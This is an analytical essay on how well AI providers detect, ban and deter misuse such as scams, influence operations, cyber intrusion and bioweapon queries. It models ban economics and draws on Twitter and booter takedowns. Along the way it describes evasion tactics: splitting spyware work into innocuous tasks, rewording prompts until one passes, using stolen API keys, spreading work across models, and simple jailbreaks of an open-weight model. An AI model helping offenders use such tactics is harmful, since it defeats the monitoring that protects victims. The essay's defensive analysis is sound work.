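Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers but still monitors their use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers check all traffic, and its *API and data retention* lets the company keep flagged conversations for up to two years. But the provider can't go back through unflagged requests and connect them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually.

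Some misuse, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe, is obvious from one message, but an extortion campaign may not be. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets through. A system that checks each prompt separately can't detect that the attempts are related.

Both companies are trying to close this gap. Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable and Mythos models. It is also introducing a system in which large customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and Anthropic's software analyses it there. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can still use the Fable models with zero retention. OpenAI is testing a similar system.

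Many customers also use a model through a cloud company, which may do the monitoring instead of the developer. The table shows the usual arrangements in late 2026.

| Model and route | Content kept for monitoring | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | Everything, for 30 days | Anthropic |
| Older Claude models with zero retention, from Anthropic | Flagged conversations, for up to two years | Anthropic |
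| Claude Fable, through Amazon Bedrock | Everything, for up to 30 days | Amazon |
| Claude Opus 4.8, through Amazon Bedrock | Only suspected child abuse images | Amazon |
| OpenAI models, from OpenAI | Logs that may include content, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models with zero retention, from OpenAI | Only suspected child abuse images | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models, through Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Amazon's automated systems |
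| Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, through Google Cloud | Everything, for up to 30 days | Google |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted it had to let AWS send their prompts to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS itself now reviews the content and doesn't share it with model developers. AWS can suspend an offender, but Anthropic can't read those conversations to check whether the same person also has a Claude account.

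The arrangement at Google is less clear. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data there. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier flags something suspicious. By default, it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging.

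Companies don't publish how much of their traffic takes each route, and we would also need to know how common misuse is on each one. Suppose a provider can't see 40% of its traffic. If misuse is as common there as elsewhere, 40% of misuse is hidden. If misuse is only a fifth as common there, because those customers are mostly banks and hospitals, about 12% of misuse is hidden.

### Stolen keys and shared accounts

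Thieves can use the accounts of customers who are unlikely to run scams themselves, such as banks and hospitals. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a market in which brokers sell stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, who use up each key and replace it. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its keys, switched to using them automatically, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Attackers also target software that holds keys for many services. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that they exploited a flaw in one such program, LiteLLM, within 36 hours.

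A provider can still monitor traffic from a stolen key, but the traffic appears to come from the key's owner. To notice the theft, the provider has to recognise unusual activity on the account, which is harder without a record of the owner's earlier requests.

Intermediaries that pool many users in one account create a similar problem. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules. Under Anthropic's new system, alerts will go to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. That should work well when a bank's security team is looking for a rogue employee, but it would work badly if the customer were a reseller that earned money from the offender. The system's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts.

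### From a flag to a stopped offender

Most evidence on flagging comes from tests, in which monitors usually find 70% to 96% of violations. Real offenders can get past safeguards much more often by changing how they ask. Anthropic's threat report describes someone in Iran who was building spyware to use against other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the person split the work into ordinary web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions.

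Providers don't always close a flagged account, especially if it belongs to a business. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, usually lets customers explain or fix the problem first, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Reviewers may also have limited information. OpenAI is testing a system in which its staff would see the category and severity of an alert but couldn't read the conversation. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" for customers who have opted out of human review.

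A ban also doesn't always stop the offender. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind it to try again. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, and by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Ordinary rule-breakers may give up more easily. Most Wikipedia contributors whom moderators blocked for the first time weren't blocked again within six months.

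### Which comparison fits which misuse?

Spam filters, banks and social media platforms catch very different shares of abuse, so an estimate for AI misuse depends on which one we compare it to. Five features of a type of misuse help in choosing the comparison: whether a victim complains, whether the harm is visible in the conversation, how often the offender repeats the misuse, whether it has a fixed signature, and how closely it resembles legitimate work.

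| Misuse | Does a victim complain? | Visible harm? | Repeated? | Fixed signature? | Resembles legitimate work? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | Rarely to the AI provider | Yes | Often | Yes | Hardly ever | Bulk spam |
| Bulk scams | To a bank or the police | Sometimes | Very often | Sometimes | Often | Payments that victims authorise |
| Influence operations | Rarely; researchers may notice | Sometimes | Very often | Sometimes | Often | Hate speech on Facebook |
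| Cyber intrusion | Sometimes, but not to the AI provider | Often | Often | Sometimes | Often | Stolen card payments |
| Biological weapons questions | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Money laundering |

Providers can detect both known child abuse images and bulk spam without waiting for a victim to complain, because they can recognise material that others have already identified.

A scammer's conversation is harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes recruitment fraudsters who asked Claude to make their messages, written in poor English, sound like a native speaker's. Millions of honest people ask for the same thing. Banks face this problem when a deceived customer willingly sends money, and they publish no catch rate for those payments.

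Detecting influence operations is more like detecting hate speech, because a reviewer has to know who is speaking and why. An account that Anthropic linked to Russian influence work in the Central African Republic produced articles that mostly looked like a local journalist's.

The comparison between hackers and card thieves is looser. Both may use someone else's account and make many attempts, but a cardholder soon sees a payment they didn't make, while a company may not notice a thief using its key to an AI service.

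Biological weapons questions most resemble money laundering, because nobody reports them and most similar activity is legitimate. But the 2–4% of criminal income that authorities seize would be a poor guide to the share of these questions that providers catch, because seizure comes at the end of a long investigation and AI providers build monitors specifically for biology.

### Illustrative ranges

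The ranges below are illustrative assumptions, informed by the evidence and comparisons above. They count offenders, and blocking an answer does not by itself count as acting against an offender. The low ends of V exclude most of the misuse that only a cloud company can see, while the high ends include much of it.

| Misuse | V | F | A | S | Caught (V × F × A) | Stopped (V × F × A × S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
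| Known child abuse images | 80–98% | 90–99% | 95–100% | 40–80% | 68–97% | 27–78% |
| Bulk scams | 70–95% | 20–70% | 40–80% | 20–50% | 6–53% | 1–27% |
| Influence operations | 70–95% | 20–60% | 50–90% | 20–50% | 7–51% | 1–26% |
| Cyber intrusion | 60–90% | 30–90% | 50–90% | 10–50% | 9–73% | 1–36% |
| Biological weapons questions | 80–98% | 20–90% | 30–90% | 30–80% | 5–79% | 1–64% |

For known child abuse images, the only large uncertainty is what happens after the ban. OpenAI scans uploaded images even for customers with zero data retention, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes similar checks. A report to the authorities may lead to an arrest, but the banned user may also return under another name.

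For scams and influence operations, the main uncertainty is the share flagged. The low estimates assume that most offenders ask only for translation, editing or articles that look normal. The high estimates assume that offenders' volume and reused templates make them detectable. The resulting catch rates, from 6% or 7% to just over 50%, are close to the two most useful figures from Facebook, 3–5% for hate speech in 2021 and 52% for all violations in 2025. The estimates were chosen partly to match those figures, because no closer measurements exist.

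For cyber intrusion, the largest source of uncertainty in the final result is the share of banned offenders who stop. That estimate ranges from 10% to 50%, a fivefold difference, compared with a threefold difference for the share flagged. Hackers send many requests, which gives a monitor many chances to flag them, but a professional with a supply of stolen keys can return within minutes of a ban. The low end assumes that most offenders are professionals of this kind, and the high end assumes that many are beginners who give up or move to another company's model.

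The catch rate has the widest range for questions about biological weapons. Someone who asks directly or keeps probing for weeks should be easy to flag, but someone who asks three careful questions that could come from a vaccine researcher may never be flagged. Reviewing flagged accounts is also difficult, because the reviewer has to distinguish misuse from legitimate research. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) notes that even most expert red teamers lack the specialist knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The catch rate also understates the protection, since withholding one crucial answer may prevent harm even if the account stays open.

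A single good measurement would narrow these ranges. If a provider established that it flags 80% of the people seeking help with biological weapons, the range for the share caught would shrink from 5–79% to 19–71%. Most of the remaining spread would come from uncertainty about the share of flagged people whose accounts it restricts or closes.

The low end of each range assumes that every step goes badly for the provider, and the high end assumes that every step goes well. Against the average offender, some steps will probably go better than others. But all four may go badly against a skilled offender, who can use a stolen key, make each request look innocent, give reviewers little to act on and have a replacement account ready. The low ends are therefore more realistic for the most capable offenders than for offenders in general.

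### Do published statements contradict the ranges?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an estimate of the share of misuse it misses, so these ranges can't be checked directly, but a few statements are relevant to them.

Anthropic describes its investigators as a safety net for harms that its standard detection doesn't catch. This implies that automated detection misses some misuse, which is compatible with every range in the table. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and investigations to find the 832 accounts in its study of banned hackers, but it didn't publish how many came from each, so we don't even know how much its investigators add.

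How cases come to light is another weak test of how much misuse Anthropic catches. Its September report covers nine influence operations. Anthropic's own detection systems or investigations found at least five, while it learned of the one in the Central African Republic from a tip by researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. If nearly every case had come from outsiders, a high flagging rate would be hard to believe. But outsiders can rarely tell which AI service an operation uses, so a lack of tips is poor evidence that Anthropic misses little.

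The closest thing to a published success rate against a real offender comes from the Iranian case, where the provider refused nine in ten of one person's most openly harmful requests. The provider's model still gave that person working spyware components.

### Reasons to expect a high or a low rate

Unlike Facebook and the banks, an AI provider can read the whole conversation on its own service, including the drafts and instructions that offenders would never publish. Many offenders are careless about what they reveal in these conversations. The Bangladeshi operator named a program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and software that disguises internet traffic, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for.

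Offenders also increasingly automate their work, which can make them easier to recognise. Anthropic found influence operations that reused files of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A provider that identifies such a file can search for other accounts that use it. Providers can also use a strong AI model to read far more conversations than human reviewers could.

An AI provider may find an operation before it does any harm. A social media platform usually discovers a propaganda network after it starts posting, whereas an AI provider can notice someone planning it. Anthropic reports that most of the influence content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it disrupted several operations before they built an audience.

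However, these examples all come from offenders Anthropic caught, who are probably more careless than those it missed. For example, Anthropic found a small Russian team developing attack drones. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the team contained only ordinary freelance work. If the team had split its drone work into pieces that looked equally ordinary, Anthropic might not have found the team.

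Providers also get very little feedback from victims. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department figure that people report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Even when they do, investigators may not be able to tell that the attacker used AI. Sophos could tell in one case because the attacker had left the development tools on a device that Sophos staff could examine. If we assume that investigators identify the AI service in one reported attack out of ten, the provider could learn from victims about only 1.5% of attacks.

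An offender can also divide the work between companies, so that each provider has only some of the conversations. OpenAI found that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, and a Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report ran a private model alongside Claude. An offender can deliberately send the harmless-looking parts to a closely monitored service and do the rest on a private model.

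Reading the conversation helps most when the harm is visible in it. On a service that keeps and reviews its traffic, a catch rate in the upper half of the range is therefore plausible for people who openly seek biological weapons or have an AI agent break into a company's network. The lower half is more likely for scammers who ask only for better English, because even a stronger model can't detect an intention they never reveal.

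## Does a low catch rate still change the economics of mass misuse?

A provider that catches only one harmful task in 20 can still make mass misuse unprofitable if replacing a banned account costs enough. Bans at that rate add about half a cent to the cost of each task when a new account costs 10 cents, and more than $10 when it costs $200.

### A simple break-even model

Suppose an offender uses an account for one task after another, such as writing scam messages. Each task carries a probability q that the provider bans the account before the offender gets anything useful, and a replacement costs c. On average, an account completes (1 − q)/q tasks before the ban, or 19 if q is 5%. Dividing the cost of the account by that number gives the value at which a task breaks even:

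Break-even value of a task = cq / (1 − q)

An offender loses money on any task worth less than this. All the inputs in this table are assumptions:

| Replacement cost | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 10 cents |
| $20 | 20 cents | $1.05 | $5 | $20 |
| $200 | $2.02 | $10.53 | $50 | $200 |

When q, the chance of a ban, is low, doubling the replacement cost raises the break-even value almost as much as doubling q. With a replacement cost of $20 and a q of 5%, the break-even value is $1.05. Doubling the cost raises it to $2.11, while doubling q raises it to $2.22. Making accounts ten times as expensive has the same effect as raising q from 5% to about 34%.

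Making banned accounts harder or more expensive to replace can also burden innocent users less than a more sensitive classifier would. An honest customer usually opens an account once, while an offender has to open another after every ban. If each new account requires a five-minute identity check, someone who needs 50 accounts spends more than four hours on checks. The main exceptions are innocent users who lack the right documents or whom the provider bans by mistake.

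The model assumes that every task carries the same risk. As with repeated detection, the provider may almost never flag some offenders even when its average catch rate is higher, so bans cost those people almost nothing. The model also overstates the cost of losing a subscription. A banned user who would have paid another $20 next month anyway loses only the unused part of this month's subscription.

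### What a task is worth

A single spam email can earn very little. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, about 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth roughly $2,700 in total, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email. At the going rate of about $80 per million, hiring someone to send the emails would have cost around ten times that total.

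With margins that thin, a tiny extra cost per message is enough to ruin the business. If a spammer asked an AI model to write every email separately and accounts cost 10 cents each, bans would add half a cent per email, more than 600 times what the average email in the study earned. But a spammer can also ask for one template and send it 350 million times, and then even a $10 cost makes no difference. A low ban rate can therefore stop misuse that needs the model for every message while barely affecting misuse that needs it only once.

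Many scams fall between these extremes. Suppose one AI-written message in 1,000 leads to a theft of $200, so each message is worth 20 cents on average. If each message carries a 5% chance of a ban, the scam makes money when accounts cost 10 cents and loses money when they cost $20.

This effect doesn't help spam filters, because a blocked email costs the spammer almost nothing. A filter that blocks half of all spam only forces spammers to send twice as much, which is why email services need catch rates so close to 100%. A lower rate can be enough for an AI provider that bans accounts, as long as the accounts are worth something.

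### What accounts really cost

Many online services try to stop fake accounts by texting a code to each new user's phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards will receive these codes for a fee, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 services. The averages below, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, cover the year to July 2025.

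| Country of the phone number | Price per verification (measured) | Added cost per task if q = 5% (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.4 cents |
| UK | $0.10 | 0.5 cents |
| US | $0.26 | 1.4 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 17 cents |
| Japan | $4.93 | 26 cents |

Jon Roozenbeek, the project's co-leader, called the costs of the cheap verifications "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Verifications cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers have to show photo ID. At US prices, a provider would have to raise q from 5% to 50% to impose the same cost on offenders as a q of 5% does at Japanese prices.

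However, an offender in Tokyo can buy a British phone number. Other users can't see the number behind a chatbot account, so the offender only has to pay the price in the cheapest country that the provider accepts. Prices of numbers for WhatsApp and Telegram accounts rose by 15% and 12% in the month before national elections, probably because users of those apps can see each other's numbers, so propagandists need local ones.

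Providers can also block cheap phone numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with numbers from another. Much of the difference depended on whether the numbers were virtual, which platforms have learned to recognise, or came from physical SIM cards. If an offender has to pay for failed attempts too, a working verification at the average US price costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second. Blocking virtual numbers therefore raises an offender's costs only until they switch to a vendor whose numbers work more often.

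These prices are for a code, which is only part of the cost of an account, and Cambridge's published averages don't include AI services. We lack sound research on resale prices for AI accounts, so any value of c for them is an assumption. A free account may cost little more than the code, but a paid one also needs a working payment method.

Offenders who use stolen keys don't pay at all. The extortion group that Anthropic describes got its keys from break-ins it was committing anyway. While the supply of stolen keys lasts, c is close to zero for these offenders, and even a high ban rate adds little to their costs.

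### Is a ban a punishment?

The economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version of his model, a person commits a crime if the gain is larger than p × f, where p is the probability of punishment and f is the loss from being punished. If people care only about the average result, doubling p deters them as much as doubling f.

Real offenders seem to respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more consistent evidence that likely punishment deters crime than that severe punishment does. The chance of getting caught seems to matter in particular. A long sentence is a distant prospect, and many people don't know what sentence they would face. In the Wikipedia data, longer blocks didn't reduce reoffending,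 which fits this pattern.

This is compatible with the break-even model, in which a higher replacement cost works about as well as better detection. The research on deterrence mostly concerns people who hope they will never be caught, while a large operation can plan for bans as a business expense. If it attempts 10,000 tasks with a 5% chance of a ban on each, it will lose about 500 accounts, which at $20 each is $10,000. An amateur with one account is more like the people in the research, and may stop because a ban comes quickly, whatever the account cost.

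A ban is a small punishment if the offender stays anonymous, because f is only the cost of a new account. Identifying the offender can make f much larger. Suppose each task carries a one in 10,000 chance of a prosecution that would cost the offender $50,000. That adds an average of $5 per task, almost five times what a 5% chance of a ban adds with $20 accounts. These numbers are invented, and the risk of prosecution adds no cost for an offender whose local police won't act.

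Offenders also have to know about the risk. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts telling people who searched for ways to knock websites offline that doing so was illegal. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) summarises research which found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. The apparent effect vanished soon after they ended, and similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

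### Twitter's purge of accounts for sale

Twitter provided an unusually direct test of mass bans. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account. Sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day, and their prices hardly changed.

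The researchers used the purchases to build a classifier that recognised how each seller named and registered accounts, and it identified several million fakes. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered, including accounts they hadn't sold yet. The 95% figure comes from the same purchased accounts that the researchers used to build the classifier, so it could be too high. But when they bought 14,067 more accounts from ten sellers right after the purge, 90% were already suspended.

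Two weeks later, only 54% of newly bought accounts arrived suspended. The sellers had begun to register new ones that the classifier hadn't caught.

| | Accounts suspended on arrival (measured) | Cost per working account at 4 cents each (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the purge | 90% | 40 cents |
| Two weeks later | 54% | about 9 cents |

The derived costs assume that buyers paid for the dead accounts. Many sellers promised to replace accounts that didn't work, so those sellers bore some of the loss. Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in the list price.

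The purge worked far better against sellers' stock than Twitter's routine enforcement had. Twitter had previously caught only 8% of the accounts the researchers bought and left unused, because its systems mostly looked for accounts that were already sending spam. Sellers could safely keep accounts for months, and some charged extra for older ones. An AI provider that waits for harmful behaviour before it acts has the same weakness, because it can ban the account an offender is using but miss the others they hold in reserve.

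Checks at registration raised prices for longer. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without. Phone-verified Facebook and Google accounts cost up to 150 times as much as an ordinary Twitter account, although the researchers couldn't check whether those accounts were real. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, stopped 92% of the sellers' attempts when Twitter required them, but they had little effect because each failure cost almost nothing and the sellers tried more often.

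### Cutting off payments

Some things are much harder for criminals to replace than accounts. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues, traced the businesses behind spam, partly by buying the advertised goods. It found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and software in its data. Spammers could register a new web address within minutes, but few banks would process their payments.

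In *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues studied companies' efforts to cut off payments to merchants who sold counterfeits of their products through spam. The companies made test purchases to identify the merchants' banks, then complained through the card networks. These complaints could get the merchants' accounts closed. The closures disrupted sales far more than the loss of a web address usually did, though some merchants found other banks or hid their transactions better.

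PayPal did something similar in 2017 when it closed the accounts of sites that sell cyberattacks. The sites' revenue dropped significantly, but they moved to cryptocurrency, as Vu and colleagues note. The move still hurt the sellers, because cryptocurrency is less convenient for customers.

When an AI provider bans only the login, the offender can open another account with the same payment card, device and verified identity. Blocking those too forces the offender to replace even the most expensive of them after each ban, though stolen cards and borrowed identities limit how much that costs.

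### Taking down attack-for-hire sites

The longest series of enforcement studies concerns booters, sites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month. They flood a chosen website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Police first seized a large group of these sites in December 2018, taking control of 15 web addresses. Attacks fell for a few weeks and then recovered.

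Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022 and May 2023. Vu and colleagues tracked visits to the sites and compared four sources of attack data: two networks of decoy servers, alerts from the security company Netscout, and the booters' own published totals.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48, about half of those operating | 11 |
| Share that returned | 52% | 100% |
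| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% | No clear change |
| Time until attacks recovered | Six weeks at most | – |

Reopening was much easier than winning back customers. The booters that returned after the first wave drew about 5,000 visits a day, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 before. Nearly half of the owners never came back, and at least one tried to sell the software. Yet the number of attacks recovered, because small new services opened and the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

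Even the temporary drop may have been partly seasonal. Attacks also fell around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, in two of the four data sources. If the police caused all of a 30% drop and it lasted six weeks, they prevented about 3.5% of a year's attacks. They would have to repeat this every six weeks to keep attacks down by 30%, but the second wave of takedowns had almost no effect.

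Police took down 27 more booters in December 2024. Polish police later arrested four people who ran such services. According to the Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*, several of them had operated sites that US authorities had already seized, so losing a website hadn't stopped them.

The police also tried to reduce trust in the market. Before the 2022 seizures, the NCA set up fake booters that let people register, then warned them they were breaking the law. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that customers who fear the next booter may belong to the police have a strong reason to stay away. An AI provider could use a similar tactic against resellers of its accounts. If it regularly bought accounts and banned the rest of each seller's stock, buyers would have less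 reason to pay in advance.

An AI provider owns the service that offenders want to use, so it can ban accounts every day with little effort, whereas police needed months of investigation and cooperation between countries for each wave of seizures. The Twitter and booter results are therefore better evidence about the effect of a single large purge than about steady enforcement.

### Switching to another model

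Safeguards can't raise an offender's costs by more than the cost of switching to the best substitute. Suppose bans add $1 to the cost of each task, while switching to another model would add 50 cents, including the extra effort and the worse results. A sensible offender would switch. If the provider then made accounts ten times as expensive, bans would add $10 per task for an offender who stayed, but switching would still add only 50 cents.

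An offender who switches to another tool looks the same to a provider as one who gives up, because misuse of the provider's models falls in both cases. When offenders switch, though, harm to victims falls only if the substitute is worse or more expensive.

The most important substitutes are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No company can ban their users, so q is zero. The best ones are also close to the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The best American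 open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider for hacking. The most capable open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure from October doesn't mean the gap has grown again.

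Safeguards on open models are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but an independent test had a similar result. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the harmful hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

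Switching doesn't necessarily cost more, either. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot can ban people who use its servers, but someone who runs the downloaded model on rented computers avoids that risk. This takes expensive hardware and some skill, which is a real obstacle for a small-time scammer but a minor one for an organised group.

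How much the gap protects victims depends on the kind of misuse. A scammer who wants fluent English doesn't need this year's best model. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's summary of its research, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less. For this kind of fraud, safeguards can add little more than the trouble of setting up another model.

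The ceiling on how much enforcement can add to an attacker's costs is higher for hacking. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. At that price, an attacker won't pay a closed provider much more for an equally good attack. If the attack took 100 tasks on a closed model, a 5% ban probability and $200 accounts would add $1,053, roughly enough to make the attacker switch to GLM-5.3. If only the newest closed models can do the job, the provider can make the attacker pay far more until a substitute appears.

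Offenders' behaviour suggests that they lose something by switching to another model. The criminals and spies in Anthropic's September report kept using Claude, sometimes with stolen keys, although capable open models were available. They may have preferred Claude's quality or convenience. But Anthropic found misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in only one of the cases it described, which involved distillation. Offenders mostly used Claude models that open models could soon match.

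### When offenders automate

Anthropic argues that automation has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Its main example is a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. In the past, a new detection method could force a group like this to spend days or weeks rebuilding its tools.

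In the break-even model, the cost of replacing a banned account includes the offender's labour, so automating that labour weakens bans. Suppose a new account costs 10 cents but takes half an hour to set up, and the offender's time is worth $10 an hour. Replacing the account then costs $5.10, and a 5% chance of a ban adds 27 cents to each task. If an AI agent can do the setup for five cents, the replacement cost falls to 15 cents and the added cost to 0.8 cents. The provider would have to raise the chance of a ban from 5% to about 64% to add 27 cents to each task again.

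The evidence for a general shift is weaker than Anthropic's phrase suggests. Anthropic adds that capable attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory", and its example concerns security software on victims' computers. An attacker can test a malicious program against such software repeatedly without losing anything. Testing an AI provider's safeguards means sending it requests, and each one may get the attacker's account banned or give investigators another clue. In this case the group was also using Claude for the rewriting, so Anthropic disrupted the automation when it banned the group, at least until the group could connect another model.

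Defenders can automate too. Twitter's classifier worked on millions of accounts because the sellers had generated them with software that left recognisable patterns. But the sellers changed their software a few times during the ten-month study, and the classifier had to learn the new patterns each time. If agents can make these changes every day, a provider that updates its detectors once a month will fall behind.

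Automation lowers some replacement costs much more than others. An agent can fill in a registration form, solve a puzzle and order a text message in seconds. But offenders still have to buy or steal physical SIM cards, verified bank accounts and passports in other people's names, because an agent can't produce them.

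## When is partial enforcement not enough?

A provider that stops 30% of the scammers using its model prevents roughly 30% of the losses the whole group would have caused, as long as the scammers it stops are typical and don't return or switch to another model. Each person it protects is better off, however many other scams succeed. But a single successful attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, even if the provider had stopped nine earlier attempts.

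In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that preventing such harm was not something where "99% or even one in 100,000 performance is sufficient", and that OpenAI needed near perfection (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). None of the recall figures OpenAI has published for its biology monitors reaches even 99%.

### Is 99% too low?

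Whether partial enforcement is enough depends partly on how many people attempt misuse. In this table, the first two columns are assumptions, and "stopped" means that the offender gets no useful help.

| People who try each year | Chance that each succeeds with the AI's full help | Chance of an attack that year if nobody is stopped | If 30% are stopped | If 99% are stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
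| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 0.005% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 39% |

When the risk of an attack is small to begin with, stopping 30% of offenders lowers it by about 30%, just as with fraud. But if 1,000 people try and 50 are expected to succeed, stopping 30% of the 1,000 would prevent an expected 15 attacks while barely changing the chance of at least one.

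The share that a provider has to stop also depends on how much risk is tolerable:

Share to stop = 1 − (tolerable successes per year / expected successes per year without safeguards)

If the limit is one success in 1,000 years, the provider has to stop 80% of offenders in the first row, 99.5% in the second and 99.998% in the third. If the limit is one in a million years, missing even one offender in 100,000 would exceed it in the second row. Heidecke's standard therefore makes sense if OpenAI expects many serious attempts or will tolerate almost no risk. With few attempts and a looser limit, 99% would be enough.

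The share of harmful requests a safeguard blocks can be very different from the share of offenders it stops. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests at random, and an offender needs ten answers. Someone who can keep trying will need about 1,000 requests, which a program could send in a day. But if the provider bans people after their first blocked request and keeps them out, even a safeguard that blocks only half of harmful requests would let only about one offender in 1,000 get all ten answers.

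Heidecke seems to have meant the whole system, because he told Axios that human reviewers had to quickly find any harmful use that automated detection missed and prevent the harm.

### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost

Safeguards can reduce risk even if an offender could eventually get every answer, because many people will give up first. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this effect. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example is an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

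Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of the plan. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red teamer of how many requests they have fulfilled over time. The developer pays red teamers for succeeding and makes sure they don't own shares in the company, which could give them a reason to hold back. Red teamers can start with the easiest requests, while real offenders need answers in a particular order, so the test should overstate how quickly offenders progress.

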